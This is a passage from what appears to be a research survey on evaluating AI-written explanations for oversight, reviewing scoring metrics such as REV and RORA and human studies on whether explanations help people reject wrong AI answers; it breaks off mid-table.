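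An explanation's length may also affect its score. *REV* uses a form of usable information, and *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that the usable information in explanations rose with their average length across seven collections, with a correlation of 0.895. Those collections contain very different tasks, and harder tasks may need longer explanations, so the result does not show that padding an explanation raises its score. However, REV's formula does not penalize padding, so one good reason surrounded by five restatements can score as well as the reason alone.

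### Label leakage and RORA

Comparing an explanation with a vacuous baseline does not solve the problem of leakage. Jiang and colleagues showed this with StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. They compared four kinds of explanation: the relevant facts, the same facts followed by "The answer is True", a vacuous statement, and "The answer is True" alone. Each row uses a different scale, so numbers can only be compared within a row.

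| Measure | Facts | Facts and the answer | Vacuous statement | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAS | 0.02 | undefined | 0.13 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| REV | −0.04 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
| RORA | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

REV scored a bare statement of the answer higher than the facts that support it. RORA, which Jiang and colleagues propose, is the only measure in the table that scored the facts above both empty explanations and did not give a meaningfully higher score when the answer was added.

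RORA uses the question as its baseline instead of a vacuous statement. Its score is the answer's log probability given the question and explanation, minus the answer's log probability given the question alone. Before scoring, Jiang and colleagues train the evaluator in three steps to ignore words that give the answer away.

1. They train a very simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and find the words it relies on most. A model this simple cannot follow an argument, so it mostly picks up giveaways such as "True".
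2. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible answer. One copy of an explanation might now end with "The answer is False" even though the correct answer is still "True".
3. They train the evaluator on all the copies, with a penalty if its best way of predicting the answer differs from one set of copies to another. Words that change between the sets are then no longer a reliable guide, so the evaluator has to use the rest of the explanation.

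Blanking out the words that reveal the answer would be simpler, but the blanks can also reveal it. In English, a blank before a verb often means that the missing word was a negation, and Jiang and colleagues found that models learned to use such clues.

They also asked people to rate explanations by four models for 229 of the questions. RORA's scores for single explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV, but 0.36 still accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in the ratings. The result also depends on how strongly the evaluator is set to penalize reliance on giveaway words. If the penalty is too strong, the evaluator ignores useful content too, and all the scores fall towards zero.

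RORA does not test whether the facts in an explanation are true, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. One question in their experiments was whether the Great Wall of China could connect the Dodgers to the White Sox, baseball teams in Los Angeles and Chicago. A model-written explanation of the answer "True" gave the wall's length as 1,948 km. The real wall is several times longer, and a wall of 1,948 km would not reach from one city to the other, so the false length also contradicts the answer.

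There may also be no clear line between leaking an answer and supporting it. *READER* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a person or an AI wrote a text and explains its verdict. After the researchers removed the words "AI" and "HUMAN" from the explanations, another model could still recover the verdict 99.8 percent of the time. The remaining text may have included stock phrases that gave the verdict away, but it presumably also included the reasons for the verdict. If an explanation says that a text has unusually uniform sentences, a reader can guess the verdict because the explanation has supported it.

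### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Some newer measures apply the idea of usable information to parts of the reasoning. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) calculates how much each step of a reasoning trace reduces a model's uncertainty about the correct answer. A step that repeats the question should score about zero, so the measure can show where a trace is not making progress. However, it requires the correct answer, and a step that states this answer would score well even if nothing before it justified the conclusion. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem by detecting where a trace gives away the answer and withholding the credit the trace would otherwise get for helping another model.

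He et al. wanted scores that would differ between right and wrong answers. Their contrastiveness score hides any possible answers that appear in the explanation, then measures how strongly the remaining text implies each one. In one example, a model was given a photo containing a clock and answered that the time of day was noon, when it was afternoon. Its explanation mentioned the clock but not the time it showed. An automatic check gave a probability of 0.98 that the explanation implied "noon", but also 0.72 that it implied "afternoon". The contrastiveness score divides the probability for the model's answer by the total for all possible answers, which gave only 0.57, while a version of REV gave the same explanation a perfect 1.00.

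Their other score, visual fidelity, does test facts. One model turns the explanation's claims about the image into yes-or-no questions, a model that can see the image answers them, and the score is the share of claims it confirms. When He and colleagues multiplied the two scores together, the average for right answers was 0.16 higher than for wrong ones. That is much better than 0.004, but we can't tell from a difference between averages how many wrong answers would pass a given threshold. The combined score did poorly on photos taken by blind people, where the gap averaged 0.06 and was negative for one of the three models.

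Simulatability has changed too. Sun still trains a second model to predict the first one's answers, much as Hase and colleagues did, but Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, changed what the second model has to predict. It sees the first model's answer to one question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicts the first model's answer about a slightly different patient. Because it sees the original answer whether or not it gets the explanation, an explanation that only restates this answer adds nothing. Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is

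(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of possible improvement that the explanations deliver. Across 18 models it ranged from 11 to 37 percent. The measure is meant to test faithfulness, and a high score does not mean that the answers are right. A model that diagnosed heart disease in every patient over 50, and said so, would be easy to predict and often wrong.

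The score can also fall even when the explanations are no worse. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave more consistently with its explanations, and the accuracy of predictions made without seeing those explanations rose from 73 to 78.5 percent. If accuracy with explanations were 85 percent both before and after training, the score would fall from 44 to 30 percent.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, question whether the second model uses the explanations at all. They gave models examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and had them predict its decisions on new texts. The classifier got half the new texts wrong, so a model that always gave the correct answer would match it only 50 percent of the time. Models that saw no examples or explanations matched it more than 70 percent of the time on several collections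 of texts, apparently because they tended to make the same mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed little. When the researchers replaced category names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", the best-scoring explanation of this type was just the real name of the category. They recommend including such an empty explanation in every test to show whether a measure gives high scores for leakage.

Other researchers ask a large model to rate an explanation instead of calculating the information in it. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) prefers this because scores based on formulas were noisy and sensitive to an explanation's style. In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a paper on detecting misinformation, a model rates from 1 to 5 how much new knowledge an explanation adds to the claim it discusses. A model also rates how misleading the explanation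 is, but it does this by comparing the explanation with the known verdict on the claim, which an overseer would not have for a new claim.

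## Studies in which people rate explanations

Researchers often test an automatic score by checking whether it agrees with people's ratings, as Chen and colleagues did with REV. But this agreement is of little use to an overseer unless the explanations that people rate highly also help with checking. Most studies in which people rate explanations date from 2021 to 2024 and used models such as GPT-2, T5 and GPT-3, which are far weaker than those of 2026. The results for particular models are out of date, but the studies still show a good deal about how people rate explanations.

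### Preferences between people's and models' explanations

In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) compared GPT-3's explanations with ones written by crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay. They gave GPT-3 each question, its correct answer, and 8 to 24 examples of explained answers to imitate. For 250 questions from each collection of questions, three raters chose the better explanation or called a tie.

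Each cell in the table gives the percentage of ratings that favored GPT-3, then the percentage that favored the crowdworkers. The rest were ties.

| Collection | GPT-3 imitating crowdworkers | GPT-3 imitating the researchers | Best of five from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 to 20.3 | 78.9 to 7.2 | 93.5 to 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 to 52.7 | 45.7 to 44.5 | 70.1 to 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 to 63.6 | 40.7 to 49.6 | 43.2 to 49.9 |

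For the last column, the researchers trained another model on people's judgments of which explanations were acceptable and used it to pick one of five explanations that GPT-3 had written.

The well-known finding that people often prefer GPT-3's explanations therefore depends on which explanations they are compared with. Many CoS-E explanations are ungrammatical, so they are not hard to beat. ECQA's explanations also argue against the wrong answers, but the raters never saw those answers, so the arguments may have looked like padding. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the ratings slightly against ECQA.

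They also told raters to treat the given answer as correct even if they disagreed with it. In pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they thought its answer was wrong. The instruction makes the ratings cleaner, but it also means raters don't have to decide whether the answer is correct, as an overseer would.

In a second study, people rated explanations one at a time on separate criteria. GPT-3's explanations scored well on grammar and factual accuracy but poorly on adding new information. On a scale from −1 (none) to 1 (some), they averaged 0.1 in both tasks, compared with 0.6 for ECQA and 0.2 for e-SNLI. Their scores for supporting the answer also left room for improvement, averaging 0.5 on everyday questions and −0.1 on sentence pairs.

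Whether an explanation gave new information had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether raters found it acceptable, compared with 0.31 for grammar, 0.22 for supporting the answer and 0.17 for factual truth. None of these correlations is strong, so no single criterion accounts for which explanations raters accept.

Wiegreffe and colleagues then asked GPT-3 to answer the questions. It chose the correct answer to only 50.8 percent of the everyday questions and 46 percent of the sentence pairs. Yet people gave mostly similar ratings to its explanations of the correct answers, whether or not it had chosen those answers. A good rating therefore didn't show that GPT-3 would choose the answer, let alone that it would do so for the stated reason. The researchers advised against using such explanations in real applications until someone understood why this happened.

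### Background knowledge and leaked answers

Researchers learn more by asking raters whether an explanation adds new information than by asking whether they accept it. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) showed raters 120 everyday questions with the crowdworkers' explanations from both CoS-E and ECQA. The raters judged that 85.8 percent of the ECQA explanations added background knowledge that helped answer the question, compared with 30.0 percent of those from CoS-E. They also judged that 83.3 percent of the ECQA explanations gave away the answer, compared with 43.3 percent for CoS-E.

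An explanation can do either of these things without the other. One of the researchers sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand, and three colleagues checked a sample of 100.

| | Gives away the answer | Does not give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Adds background knowledge | 6.7% | 4.8% |
| Adds none | 44.8% | 43.7% |

One question asks what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its shape. The answer is "full of air", and the explanation is that air cannot stay in an object with a hole, which gives a reason without stating the answer. Another question asks where to find a cheap book. Its explanation is just "discount shop retail shop", which gives away the answer, "discount store", and adds nothing.

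Sun and colleagues tested whether people would accept a restatement as an explanation. They wrote vacuous explanations for 100 questions and compared them with crowdworkers' explanations, asking raters which one they would use to explain the answer to someone who might lack background knowledge. In the ECQA comparison, raters chose the crowdworker's explanation for 73 percent of the questions and the vacuous one for 9 percent. They rejected both for 14 percent and accepted either for 4 percent. In the CoS-E comparison, they rejected both for 92 percent.

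People can therefore recognize an empty explanation when they can compare it with another and have a reason to care about the difference. An overseer usually sees only one explanation, and nobody asks whether it would teach someone else anything.

Explanations that gave away the answer also inflated the measured usefulness of explanations, as they had inflated the automatic scores. Sun and colleagues gave the CoS-E explanations to a T5 model trained to use them. The model answered 96 percent of questions correctly when the explanation gave away the answer without adding knowledge, 71 percent when it added knowledge without giving away the answer, and 58 percent when it did neither. The 71 percent figure is based on only 59 questions.

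### Agreement on the criteria

Ratings are a poor guide to an explanation if they depend mostly on who gives them. For ACORN, Brassard and colleagues tested 700 people, hand-picked 28, and had five of them rate each explanation. The table shows how much the raters agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It also shows how agreement changed when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replaced one of the five, and how closely GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the majority's.

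| Criterion | Agreement among people | With GPT-4o replacing one | GPT-4o's correlation with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Contrasts the answers | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Relevant | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Good overall | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| New information | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Factually true | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
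| Well written | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

People agreed well on which answer an explanation supports, but much less on whether it is true or adds anything. The agreement score for truth is low partly because raters found 84 percent of the explanations true, and when most items get the same label, a few disagreements lower this kind of score a lot. The low agreement still matters because judging truth is central to checking an argument, and these raters were carefully selected and were judging simple everyday claims.

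GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the group's about as well as another person's did, but people often disagreed with each other on these criteria, so this is a modest achievement. GPT-4o was also less useful than a third person. The majority ratings of three people had a correlation of 0.89 with those of all five, compared with at most 0.83 for two people and a model. Brassard and colleagues recommend using models for development and filtering, and people for the final evaluation.

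New information mattered far more in *ACORN* than it had to the people who rated GPT-3's explanations. In a statistical model trained to predict *ACORN*'s overall score from the other criteria, new information accounted for 58 percent of the predictive power and factual truth for 20 percent. The GPT-3 study had raters accept or reject each explanation, while *ACORN* had them give it one to five stars. *ACORN* also had raters score new information on four levels instead of two, and mixed very poor explanations with carefully written ones, which makes it easier for any criterion to show an effect.

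Even in *ACORN*, good writing could make up for missing content. GPT-3.5's explanations of everyday questions averaged 3.20 stars and ECQA's averaged 3.05, although ECQA's contained more new information and nearly always addressed the other answers. GPT-3.5's were better written and had less unnecessary material. In another collection, the researchers had GPT-3.5 improve only the fluency of some explanations. The originals and the rewrites had nearly the same average for new information (0.84 and 0.85), but the rewrites had a higher overall score (2.81 versus 2.38). The comparison is rough because the researchers rewrote only some of the explanations.

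Fluency no longer separates one model's explanations from another's. Raters found almost all of GPT-3.5's explanations in *ACORN* relevant and well written. Reviewers therefore have to rely on the criteria about content, but an absurd explanation can still meet most of them. One question asked whether a woman woke because she took sleeping pills or because her husband was snoring. GPT-3.5 argued for the pills, saying that they cause waking directly and snoring causes it indirectly. Raters marked this explanation as well written, relevant, contrastive, free of unnecessary information and somewhat informative. They also marked it as false and gave it one star. They could recognize the error because it is common knowledge that sleeping pills help people sleep.

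### Ratings compared with a model's performance

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, asked whether the explanations people rate highly are also the most useful. They used two versions of GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3. One version only wrote explanations, and the other also chose answers. Another model, BERT, then read the explanations and tried to answer the questions. Three of the researchers rated 200 examples from ECQA and 200 from e-SNLI, answering five yes-or-no questions about each explanation. The table shows the results for ECQA, where BERT had to choose among five answers.

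| | GPT-2 that only explained | GPT-2 that also answered | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | 51% | 32% | 68% |
| Factually correct | 44% | 33% | 59% |
| Gives a valid line of reasoning | 29% | 11% | 49% |
| Adds new information | 13% | 21% | 17% |
| BERT's accuracy with these explanations | 46.0% | 46.8% | 94.5% |

Raters found valid reasoning almost three times as often in the first model's explanations as in the second's, yet BERT was equally accurate with both. It reached that accuracy only after training on each model's explanations. When it was trained only on the crowdworkers' explanations, its accuracy was 25.3 percent with the first model's explanations and 23.1 percent with the second's, not much better than guessing and worse than the 33.8 percent it reached with no explanation.

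Kunz and colleagues suggest that false but new information may have helped BERT by accident. One question was how an archaeologist felt when he saw artifacts he knew were fake, and the models had to explain why "painful memories" was wrong. The first model wrote that painful memories are not a feeling, which is sensible but adds little. The second wrote that a person who fears being embarrassed is a bad person, which is nonsense, but the word "embarrassed" may have helped BERT find a better answer. The researchers did not test this idea.

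The paper's title claims more than the table supports. Crowdworkers' explanations were rated the most valid and were also by far the most useful to BERT, so ratings did track usefulness when the gap was large. Some of that usefulness probably came from leakage, since some explanations in ECQA just say that an option is not correct. The evidence that ratings don't track usefulness comes from comparing the averages of two small models, and the ratings and accuracies for e-SNLI were nearly the same for both. Explanations that help BERT may also not help people, since a person would be unlikely to benefit from the remark about embarrassment.

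### Ratings compared with people's answers

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, measured usefulness with people. Five people answered each question, read a model's explanation and answered again. The researchers used the majority answer before and after reading to put each explanation in one of three categories:

- It was useful if people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards.
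- It was not useful if they were wrong afterwards.
- The researchers were unsure if people were right both times.

The explanations came from GPT-3 and two sizes of T5. The yes-or-no questions came from StrategyQA and the science questions from OpenBookQA.

| | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, all three models | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3 only | 20.3% | 25.8% | 53.9% |
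| StrategyQA, smaller T5 only | 15.1% | 44.1% | 40.8% |
| OpenBookQA, all three models | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |

The smaller T5 answered StrategyQA questions more accurately than GPT-3 (67 percent to 60 percent), but its explanations were useful less often. Across all three models, whether an answer was correct barely predicted whether its explanation would be useful.

These definitions may make the explanations look worse than they were. Nearly half of the StrategyQA explanations could not count as useful, because people already had the right answer. People corrected their answers to at least 34 percent of the questions they first got wrong. The figure could be higher, because "not useful" also covers cases where people started with the right answer and the explanation misled them. An explanation that gives someone good grounds to keep a right answer counts as "unsure", although an overseer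 would value it.

The definitions can also make an explanation look better than it was. People often disagreed about the StrategyQA questions before they read an explanation, so many of the first answers were probably guesses. If two people out of five were right at first and one more switched to the right answer, the explanation counted as useful. The researchers do not describe a group that answered twice without an explanation, which would have shown how often people switch anyway.

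A false explanation can also be useful in this sense. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, a movement of the 1920s in African American literature and art. The model's explanation dated the start of the movement to the late 1600s and gave Capone's birth year as 1888. The false date for the movement led people to the right answer, "yes".

Joshi and colleagues then had people rate the StrategyQA explanations on eight properties, and estimated how each property affected people's chance of answering correctly after reading an explanation. The table shows their estimates converted to changes in the odds, averaged over the other properties.

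| Property | Change in the odds of a right answer |
|---|---|
| Concise | +19% |
| Factually valid | +16% |
| Grammatical | +13% |
| Contrasts the answers | +3% |
| Gives away the model's answer | +2% |
| Supports the model's answer | −1% |
| Free of irrelevant invention | −7% |
| Adds new information | −16% |

These effects are small, and the researchers conclude that no property is a good indicator of usefulness by itself. The estimates come without margins of error, so the negative one for new information is not evidence that new information does harm. But it also doesn't support the idea that new information makes an explanation more useful. Leakage makes little difference on average, perhaps because revealing the model's answer helps people when the answer is right and misleads them when it is wrong.

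Pairs of properties did no better. The pair with the largest positive effect was good grammar with a leaked answer, but the uncertainty in that estimate was more than twice the effect. The odds of a right answer were above even only for larger combinations, including one with every property except support for the model's answer and freedom from irrelevant invention. Eight properties can combine in 256 ways, so a modest result for one combination is weak evidence. Given these estimates, the paper's abstract overstates the evidence linking conciseness and new information to usefulness.

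Raters also often disagreed about whether an explanation had these properties, with average agreement ranging from 0.17 to 0.27 depending on who wrote the explanations. The study shows that ratings like these are a poor way to pick out useful explanations. It does not prove that the criteria are irrelevant to usefulness, because noisy ratings would hide a real effect.

### Why an empty explanation can satisfy

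Psychologists noticed long before language models that people sometimes accept a reason that explains nothing. In 1978, Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a copying machine. The person gave no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). When the request was for five copies, 60 percent of people agreed without a reason, 93 percent with the empty reason and 94 percent with the real one. When it was for 20 copies, 24 percent agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42 percent agreed when they heard the real one.

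Langer and her colleagues called reasons that only restate the request "placebic," and proposed that people examine a reason only when something prompts them to. If that is right, an explanation that only restates the answer should be most likely to persuade a reviewer who has many routine answers to approve and little at stake in each. But the study tested whether people would let someone go first at a copying machine, and they may grant that favor without believing they have learned anything.

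*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews studies of placebic explanations from computers and finds mixed results. In a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, placebic explanations increased people's reported trust in a system that recommended healthy choices, as real explanations did. In a later experiment, people agreed more with an AI classifier when it gave placebic explanations than when it gave none. But in two other experiments, placebic explanations improved people's opinion of a decision only if they thought a human had made it. One of these measured trust in the decision, and the other measured perceived bias in removing online comments.

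Shymanski and colleagues tested whether people are more satisfied with informative explanations than with empty ones. They asked 189 Americans at what age hypothetical people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most money over their lives. Participants practiced on 10 cases and saw the correct age after each one. A third of them got no explanation, a third got an empty ("placebic") one, and a third got an informative ("actionable") one. All participants then solved 10 new cases without explanations.

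When the best age to file was 70, the placebic explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that the person has a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. Only the actionable explanation gives a rule that a participant could use in another case.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
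| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In the test, people who had read actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who had read placebic ones, which did not help. They also did better than people who had read no explanation. That difference was not quite significant when measured in years, but it was when measured by the bonuses people earned for accuracy.

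Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI whichever kind of explanation it gave. The researchers tested for equivalence and found that any difference was probably less than half a point on a seven-point scale, though the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). For ratings of how much the explanations had helped people understand, they could establish neither a difference nor an equivalence.

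The researchers expected people to be more satisfied with placebic explanations than with none, but satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly between those groups. The experiment therefore did not fully reproduce the copying-machine effect. It suggests that satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation's content, but not that people are always more satisfied with an empty explanation than with none.

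People who made fewer errors in the test also rated the explanations as more helpful (a correlation of −0.32 between errors and ratings). They gave these ratings after seeing their test results, so some may have credited the explanations for their success. The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves to match correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an informative explanation would also have helped people notice a wrong answer.

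Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation, which may be why they were satisfied with restatements. Raters who compared vacuous explanations with ECQA's usually rejected the vacuous ones.

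## Experiments in which people accept or reject an answer

Several experiments approximate an overseer's task, which is to decide what to do about an answer rather than to rate the explanation. People read a question and a model's answer, with or without an explanation, and decide whether the answer is right. The researchers already know which answers are right, so they can count how often people accept a wrong one and see whether explanations make this more common.

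### Separate figures for right and wrong answers

An overall accuracy figure can hide a large increase in over-reliance. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details, such as a project's location and findings, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers made 30 percent of the answers wrong, for example by moving a Scottish project to Alberta in Canada. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the rest saw only an explanation written by a language model.

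Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the share of answers they accepted did. Accepting a wrong answer raises the acceptance rate and lowers accuracy, so the two figures together show how people treated the wrong answers:

share of wrong answers accepted = (share of all answers accepted − accuracy + 0.30) ÷ 0.60

For the group with explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or about 60 percent. The two rows marked "calculated" were worked out the same way and are approximate.

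| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

People who had only an explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people who had three paragraphs. Their overall accuracy stayed close to that of the other groups because they hardly ever rejected a right answer. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, the explanation group would have been the most accurate of the three, at about 92 percent, while still accepting 60 percent of the wrong answers.

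The participants' instructions probably made the explanations more persuasive. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, but the researchers had told the model to justify every answer. Those who believed the description had reason to treat the explanation as a second opinion. The model sometimes wrote an argument against a wrong answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations, so a model that always followed its instructions might have misled people more often.

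The gap between the groups was largest for answers that were lists or summaries. For short answers, such as a location, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. People trusted the explanations no more than they trusted the article or the paragraphs, but their trust in the AI that produced the answers was higher with the explanations (5.4 out of 7) than with the article (4.1).

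No group saw the answers without support, so the experiment compares explanations with evidence but can't show whether giving an explanation is worse than giving no support.

### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod and colleagues included a group that saw only the answer. They recruited high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but few could have solved the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

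The researchers randomly divided people into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

People who saw only the answer accepted 57.3 percent of the answers, and 47.3 percent of those they accepted were wrong. Accepted wrong answers were therefore 27.1 percent of all answers, and since half of all answers were wrong, people accepted 54.2 percent of the wrong ones. For each group, the table gives the share of wrong answers accepted and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which would be zero for someone who could not tell them apart.

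| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. With one-sided explanations, acceptance was 13.6 points higher for right answers and 3.8 points higher for wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but persuasion alone would raise the acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The paper also states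 that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest with the answer alone.

The data are also too few to support the opposite conclusion, that explanations inform people. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong answers accepted runs from 44 to 64 percent with the answer alone and from 48 to 67 percent with a one-sided explanation. A one-sided explanation could therefore have made people much more likely to accept a wrong answer, or somewhat less likely.

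The significance tests compare every other group with the one that saw arguments for and against, so none of them compares a trace or a one-sided explanation with the answer alone. The main conclusion depends on that comparison. Two results favor arguments for and against. People who saw them judged more answers correctly than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for making four comparisons on each outcome. People who saw a trace and people who saw arguments for and against both judged about 60 percent of answers correctly.

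A person who guessed would be right half the time, so none of these texts helped much. Fok and Weld's theory would predict this result for readers who cannot verify the answer.

The experiment gives clearer evidence about what people accept as an explanation. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanations, at 83 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for the traces. Yet the one-sided explanations were the texts with the least claim to be faithful, since a different model had written them.

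People also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7 percent of those answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly, compared with 35.6 percent accepted and 66.7 percent judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful. Most of the answers whose traces people found unhelpful were wrong, so readers who became suspicious of a confusing trace were often right.

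### Explanations compared with passages and links

People can be shown retrieved passages instead of an explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, with 20 claims per person. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group had no help, one saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and one saw an explanation by ChatGPT that drew on the same paragraphs and gave a verdict. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims.

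People judged 59 percent of the claims correctly without help, 73 percent with the paragraphs and 74 percent with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs. The explanation no longer looks like the better tool when the results are split by whether ChatGPT was right. The table includes two further groups.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
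|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation followed it 65 percent of the time and did worse than people who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. However, no group saw ChatGPT's verdict without its explanation, and the word "false" alone might have misled many of the same people.

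People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but its explanation named a town in Massachusetts where he died and a cemetery in New York where he was buried. A reader can catch that kind of mistake by checking the argument alone, without knowing anything about Hughes.

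Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used a larger sample and registered their analysis in advance. Each of 308 Americans answered eight factual questions after seeing an AI's response to each one. Half the responses had the right answer, and the researchers varied whether a response included an explanation and whether it included links to three sources. ChatGPT wrote explanations for both the right and the wrong answers. The links came from an AI search engine and led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

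| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The acceptance rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the differences between rows are still informative. Explanations increased acceptance, and the effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Links made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

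When an answer was wrong, adding an explanation seems to have undone most of the benefit of the links, though the study did not find a significant interaction between links and explanations. Explanations also made people less curious. People wanted to ask a follow-up question 65 percent of the time when a wrong answer came without links or an explanation, and 28 percent of the time when an explanation was added.

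People in this experiment were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, and there were only three, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference.

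*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) measured how confident people were in a model's answers. People overestimated the answers' accuracy when they read the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This is a good reason for the criterion against restating the input, because padding can make readers more confident without giving them grounds for it. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

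### Evidence on the same screen

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the other experiments. It found that explanations did not significantly increase over-reliance when people could read the evidence. The study is also the final chapter of Sun's thesis.

The researchers showed 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with a model's verdict and the model's confidence in it, as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone had five minutes per claim and could open the two documents the model had used by clicking a box on the same screen.

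One group read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain. Both kinds of explanation referred to particular statements in the documents. The control group read a vacuous explanation, a sentence that only restated the verdict and the percentage.

| | Vacuous sentence | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
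| Right verdicts used | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
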